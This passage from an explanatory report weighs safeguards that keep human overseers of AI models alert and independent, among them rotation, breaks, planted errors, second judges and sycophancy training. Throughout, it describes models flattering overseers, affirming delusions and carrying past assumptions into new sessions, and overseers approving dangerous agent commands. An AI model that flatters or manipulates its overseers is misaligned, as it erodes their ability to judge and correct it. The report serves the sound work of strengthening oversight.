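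Leaving the conclusion out of the notes would not be enough, because a naive newcomer who read only the eleven replies would weigh them as the predecessor did and also reach 98.9%. To correct for flattery, the newcomer would need to know that the bot might be sycophantic and what the predecessor had said before each reply. Better still, they could examine the facts the bot left out. A new tester could run their own tests and write down a verdict before reading any notes, then compare it with their predecessor's and investigate any disagreements.

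The figure of eleven depends on the starting belief, the strength of the evidence and the 99% threshold, all of which Chandra and colleagues chose arbitrarily, so it can't be used to decide how long a real assignment should last. If each reply doubled the odds instead of multiplying them by 1.5, seven replies would be enough to pass the threshold. Real messages also vary in how convincing they are, and real overseers get evidence from other sources.

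### Why replacements may not be independent

Rotation in other professions works partly because inspectors differ. A factory manager who has charmed one auditor has to start again with the next, who may be less receptive. But a sycophantic AI system can adapt to each new overseer within a few messages. If most people respond to it similarly, a developer could rotate through its whole staff and get the same mistaken verdict from most of them.

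Many newcomers will also have used the system already. Nuclear inspectors encounter reactors only at work, but an overseer may spend evenings asking the same chatbot about health, money or family. A new assignment does not remove the trust built up this way. Rotation also achieves little if the overseer moves to another model from the same developer, which may have a similar manner and similar faults. Before assigning someone, an employer could ask which systems they use privately and how much, and prefer people who mostly use something else. Restricting what staff use at home would be harder.

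Someone also has to teach newcomers the job. At nuclear fuel facilities, NRC (2026) typically allows an incoming resident inspector to overlap with the outgoing one for about three months, and requires special approval for more than six. The overlap is a sensible way to pass on knowledge of a complicated site, but the newcomer could also pick up the predecessor's blind spots. An AI developer could reduce this risk by having newcomers learn the methods on a different model, from a colleague who has never worked on the model they will judge.

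The AI system can also pass on a previous overseer's views. If an agent remembers earlier sessions, it may repeat assumptions that the previous reviewer introduced or accepted, and present them to the new one as settled facts about the project. In the logs of delusional users described earlier, a chatbot's own past messages seemed to strongly influence what it wrote next. Replacing the reviewer without also starting a new conversation and clearing the memory could leave much of the problem in place.

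Rotation is also too slow for some harms. In the four-week warmth trial, users of the warm chatbot were already more inclined to see it as a friend by the first weekly survey. Testers of Anthropic's coding agent who had answered 50 permission requests in one session were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command than those who had answered only a few. For that kind of inattention, an hour on another task might help more than a new job after a year. Rotation would do little for lost skill if the next post also comes with an AI assistant, because only practice without the assistant would restore it. Rotation seems better suited to addressing attachment to a particular model, or a mistaken belief built up over months of working with it.

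No AI developer seems to have announced that it protects overseers' judgment by limiting how long they may oversee a model. Some rotation happens by accident, since raters move between projects and many testers have been in the job for less than a year. But accidental turnover often replaces experienced people with beginners, which the factory audits suggest is the wrong way to rotate overseers. A company could also have high turnover among its raters and still leave the same few people in charge of release decisions for years.

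A developer could test deliberate rotation with a randomised trial in which half of its experienced testers swap models every three months and the rest stay put, with answers containing known faults mixed into everyone's work. It would need to analyse the first few weeks after each swap separately, because testers would be both more attentive and less familiar with the model. The developer should also compare the kinds of faults each group misses. If testers who have never shared notes keep missing the same faults, swapping them will not help catch those faults.

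## Which other safeguards have evidence behind them?

Rotation takes months to work and needs spare experts, so employers also need safeguards that work from day to day. Researchers have tested several on people, but seldom on overseers and mostly in sessions of less than a day. Each safeguard addresses only some of the four harms (changed beliefs, emotional attachment, less careful checking and loss of skill).

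### Breaks and limits on hours

Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, goes back to radar operators in the Second World War. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and respond to its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse. In a 2015 study, William Helton and Paul Russell found that complete rest restored attention better than switching to another task.

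Reviewing permission requests is more varied than watching a clock face, but the testers of Anthropic's coding agent also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Breaks therefore seem a sensible remedy for inattention. They can fail if the number of requests stays the same, because reviewers will have less time for them and will go faster.

A limit on hours might also slow attachment and changes in belief, but nobody seems to have compared overseers with different limits. The limit might have to be very strict, because in the four-week warmth trial, ten minutes a day changed how people saw a chatbot by the first weekly survey.

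### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Overseers can write down their own judgment before they see the AI's. A rater might list what a good answer must contain, and a reviewer might note which files an agent should need to change. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept the machine's output. They are meant to counter inattention, and may also preserve skill because the overseer keeps doing part of the work unaided.

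*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three forcing measures failed to reduce bias, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of whether forcing protects against manipulation in long conversations, which is the protection testers would need.

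People's preferences are a poor guide to which cognitive forcing function to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several in AI-assisted writing. Having people examine the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced overreliance without adding mental effort, but participants described a different one as more helpful.

An overseer should also keep the written judgment from the system, because a sycophantic system that knows the overseer's view is likely to agree with it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask don't tell* that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. As their title suggests, asking "Is this code safe?" is safer than telling the model that the code looks safe. But even a private judgment can be biased if months of contact with the system have already shaped it.

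### Planted errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert fake weapons into images of real bags. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat and then learns whether it was real, and the employer can track how many of the fake weapons the screener catches. Such tests are useful because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later work, they found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards.

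The same method would be easy to apply to AI agents, as long as the software blocks a planted action even if the reviewer approves it. In the earlier example, a reviewer handles 100 requests a day, and one in 500 contains a serious error. Adding two planted errors a day would raise the share of bad requests to about one in 46, which might itself make the reviewer more attentive. But ten out of eleven bad requests would then be tests, and a reviewer who realises this may start to treat every alarming request as a drill.

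Two planted errors a day are also too few to reveal a slow decline quickly. The reviewer would see 40 in four weeks. If they caught 80%, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, and a fall to 60% in a later four-week period would only just be distinguishable from chance. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the employer would need about 290 planted errors in each period, so each period would have to last roughly seven months.

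Planted errors test whether people notice faults that somebody has already thought of. They would not show that a tester who catches every coding mistake has come to believe, without good grounds, that the model is honest.

### Warnings about sycophancy

Warning overseers that a system may flatter them would take little effort. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation saying either that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and wellbeing.

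The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two sycophancy labels made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But people who saw them were still about as convinced that they were in the right as those who saw no label, and no more willing to repair the relationship. They also felt just as understood and validated, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings.

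The sycophancy labels may still have a small benefit. The margin of error included a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how strongly people felt they were in the right, and the study's smallest effect of interest was 0.15. The experiment also lasted only eight turns of conversation. Over many months, people who trusted a chatbot less might use it less, but overseers have to keep using the system they are paid to judge.

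*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective in a study of 52 people, most of them young and technically literate, but it relied on participants' own ratings and did not check whether they had read the disclaimers. Knowledge of chatbots may protect people better than disclaimers do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions and gave them a chatbot that answered half of the questions wrongly. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong.

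The main danger of warnings for an employer is that overseers may become more sceptical of a system without being protected. A survey of their trust in the system would then make the warning look successful.

### A judge who has never talked to the system

A second judge who has had no contact with a system can examine its answers without being attached to it or influenced by past conversations with it. This can reveal the effects of either harm on the first overseer before anyone acts on a mistaken verdict, though it does not prevent the harm itself.

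Some evidence, from tests on AI models rather than people, suggests that the conversation itself impairs judgment. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), models talking to simulated users with delusional ideas affirmed claims that they correctly criticised when shown them outside the conversation. Prompting a model to be honest produced some pushback, but it was agreeing again within a few turns. The samples were small, and most of the tests used only one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

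People may be affected less, but Steven Adler was briefly unsure about ChatGPT's claim to have reported itself, which suggests that even reading a transcript can influence them. It would therefore be safer for the second judge to see individual answers and claims before the conversation. The judge still needs to read the conversation, because some faults, such as growing flattery, are visible only across it.

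The second judge could be another AI system. Walsh reports advice to check facts outside the chat and to run "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another system's output. The study of consultants behind this advice tested neither measure. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI source were more accurate, while those who searched the web were not. But participants chose whether to check, so those who consulted a second AI may have differed in other ways. An AI judge doesn't get tired or bored, but it may share the first system's errors, especially if the same company trained both.

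### Separating conversation from the release decision

A company can have one group of people talk to a model and another decide whether to release it. This is meant to stop testers' attachment or changed beliefs from determining the decision. It also spares testers from having to vote against a model they have spent months with.

The closest evidence is about people judging their own past decisions. Barry Staw and colleagues studied 132 Californian banks over nine years and reported in 1997 that changes of senior management predicted larger write-offs of bad loans. The new managers had probably not approved those loans, so they had less reason to defend them. This suggests that whoever approved a model's release should not decide alone whether to withdraw it.

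However, separation removes direct knowledge of the model as well as one source of bias. OpenAI showed the danger of this when it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. A company could compensate by having testers submit written objections and requiring decision-makers to answer each one before seeing any user ratings. No published trial seems to have tested such a rule.

### Confidential reporting

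Planted errors can't reveal an overseer's attachment to a model or mistaken beliefs about it, but the overseer or a colleague may notice these problems. They need to be able to report them to someone who does not control their pay or promotion. Anyone under a non-disclosure agreement also needs explicit permission to show that person the conversations.

American aviation has had a confidential system for reporting mistakes since 1976. NASA receives the reports and removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Pilots and others have sent in more than two million reports. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when it is safe to, though it is hard to tell how many accidents the system has prevented.

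Reporting a colleague is harder. In a survey of American doctors that Catherine DesRoches and colleagues published in 2010, 17% had direct knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague in the previous three years, and about a third of those had not reported the most recent case. Their most common reason was that they thought someone else was dealing with it. Others thought nothing would happen if they reported it, or feared retaliation.

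Self-reports will probably miss the worst cases, because a person with a false belief does not think it is false. The person who receives a report might also mistake an unpopular opinion, such as the view that a model may be conscious, for a symptom, so they should ask how the tester reached that view and whether any evidence would change it. The first response should be to recheck the tester's recent work, because people would stop reporting if it led straight to suspension.

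### Training models to flatter less

Changing the model could protect everyone who uses it, including its overseers. Raters' preferences are not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Zehr, 2026) measured sycophancy at each major training stage in three open models. It was usually well established by the end of the stage in which a model learns from examples of good responses, before preference training began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 versions of models from five families. Those that had only learned to predict text seldom dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did.

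If this also holds for large commercial models, better raters alone will not remove sycophancy. Ratings can still make it worse, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

Attempts to remove sycophancy can also backfire. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models and found that an instruction not to be sycophantic made Llama agree with users more, and made two Claude models overcorrect and disagree with users more than they did without it. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on prompts that ask for an unwanted behaviour, hoping the model will stop showing that behaviour when nobody asks for it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that this method rarely led the model to correct a user's false claim. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy may also stop a model from changing its answer when the user has given it a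 good reason to.

Newer models have nevertheless improved a great deal in at least one respect. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The evaluation used more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases.

| Models | Simulated conversations in which the model reinforced delusions or mania |
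|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 | 69% to 82% |
| Newest models tested | about 2% to 36% |

The newest models' results vary widely, so an overseer's risk may depend heavily on which model they work with. These rates do not describe ordinary use, and the test covers only the reinforcement of delusions and mania, not sycophancy in general. A model that refuses to confirm that someone is a prophet could still praise mediocre code.

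Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 on sycophancy in general, but qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. A model that is too discouraging would also be a problem for overseers, because they would learn to ignore its objections.

Less sycophancy should mainly reduce the risk that overseers' beliefs will change. It will do little for reviewers who have stopped reading requests. Testers may also benefit less than the public, because they often work with a model before its developer has finished training it.

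### Less warmth and less memory

A developer could reduce attachment by making a model less warm. In the four-week warmth trial, warmth increased attachment without making the chatbot seem more helpful, which suggests that little would be lost by reducing it. Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth dose of +0.5, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, so modest cuts from there should reduce attachment. However, about 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

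The evidence is less clear on whether giving a model a neutral tone would protect people's judgment. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. Yet in the flood-barrier experiment described earlier, warmth made the assistant less persuasive. A company could reasonably give its reviewers a neutral version of an agent, but testers have to examine the personality the public will meet.

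Limiting a model's memory seems a weaker defence against attachment than limiting its warmth. In the warmth trial, memory made no difference to how much people liked the chatbot. It moved people 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, while warmth moved them 14 points. Memory also made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious, compared with 11 points for warmth. People may still feel remembered by a chatbot that has no memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

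A better reason to limit memory is to stop a system from building on its own earlier mistakes. Luthra suspects that corrections did not last in the tests with simulated users because the systems did this. Starting a new conversation is an easy precaution, but an agent with no memory of a project may repeat old mistakes. Some faults also appear only after a long history, so testers can't always start without one.

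### Prompts to seek outside views

A chatbot can also suggest that a user take a break or ask another person. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, but it does not appear to have published a test of whether they protect judgment. Transluce found that newer models more often help simulated users in crisis reach human support, but it measured only what the models write, not whether people act on it.

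Such prompts target changed beliefs and isolation. They work only if people act on them, and some do not. In Yazan and colleagues' study, some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the particular answer. Employers of overseers can do better than a prompt by designing the workflow so that a release or a dangerous action cannot go ahead without an outside opinion.

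### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand a system's limits, interpret or override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

A requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is weak if a provider can meet it with an on-screen notice. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on flattery in personal conflicts, labels made people more aware that a chatbot might mislead them but did not clearly reduce its influence. Warnings about automation bias may work differently, but the result is a reason to ask providers for evidence of how their warnings affect overseers' decisions as well as their attitudes.

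Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is similar to the second judge described above, although the Act does not require either person to be new to the system.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 was written to protect the oversight of high-risk systems in use, not the work of raters and testers who help develop a general chatbot.

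### A schedule for six overseers

Suppose a company has six people overseeing one model and the coding agent built on it. Two testers hold long conversations with the model, two reviewers approve the agent's actions, a second judge examines answers without using the model, and a manager decides on releases. The schedule below assumes a seven-hour day. Any evidence behind it comes from other groups of people or from AI models.

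| Measure | Who and when | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate half-hours of reviewing, with a short rest after each | Reviewers, daily; one covers requests while the other is off | Evidence from vigilance experiments; the mix of rest and other work is judgment |
| Two planted errors a day, with immediate feedback | Each reviewer | Evidence from visual search; the number is judgment |
| Write down a verdict before seeing the AI's | Reviewers on five requests a day; testers before each session | Mixed evidence from single decisions; the number is judgment |
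| At most two hours of conversation a day | Testers | Judgment |
| New conversation with memory cleared | Testers each morning, unless the test needs a long history | Indirect evidence from chat logs and simulations |
| Forty unlabelled answers, ten with known faults | Second judge and both testers, separately, every week | Judgment, with indirect evidence from AI models |
| One task without AI help | Reviewers, half a day a week | Judgment; the evidence on lost skill is mixed |
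| Written replies to testers' objections before seeing user ratings | Manager, before each release | Judgment, based on the GPT-4o case |
| Confidential conversation with someone outside the team | All six, monthly and on request | Judgment, with evidence from aviation that people use such systems |

The reviewers have enough time for this, since 100 careful checks at 30 seconds each take 50 minutes and each reviewer is on duty for three and a half hours. The second judge is the hardest post to fill, because the company needs someone who understands the model's subject but doesn't use the model at work or at home.

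A smaller team should keep the planted errors and the weekly comparison with the second judge, even if it has to drop most of the other safeguards. These two measures produce numbers that the company can track from month to month. Without such numbers, it could not tell whether the two-hour limit should be one hour or four.
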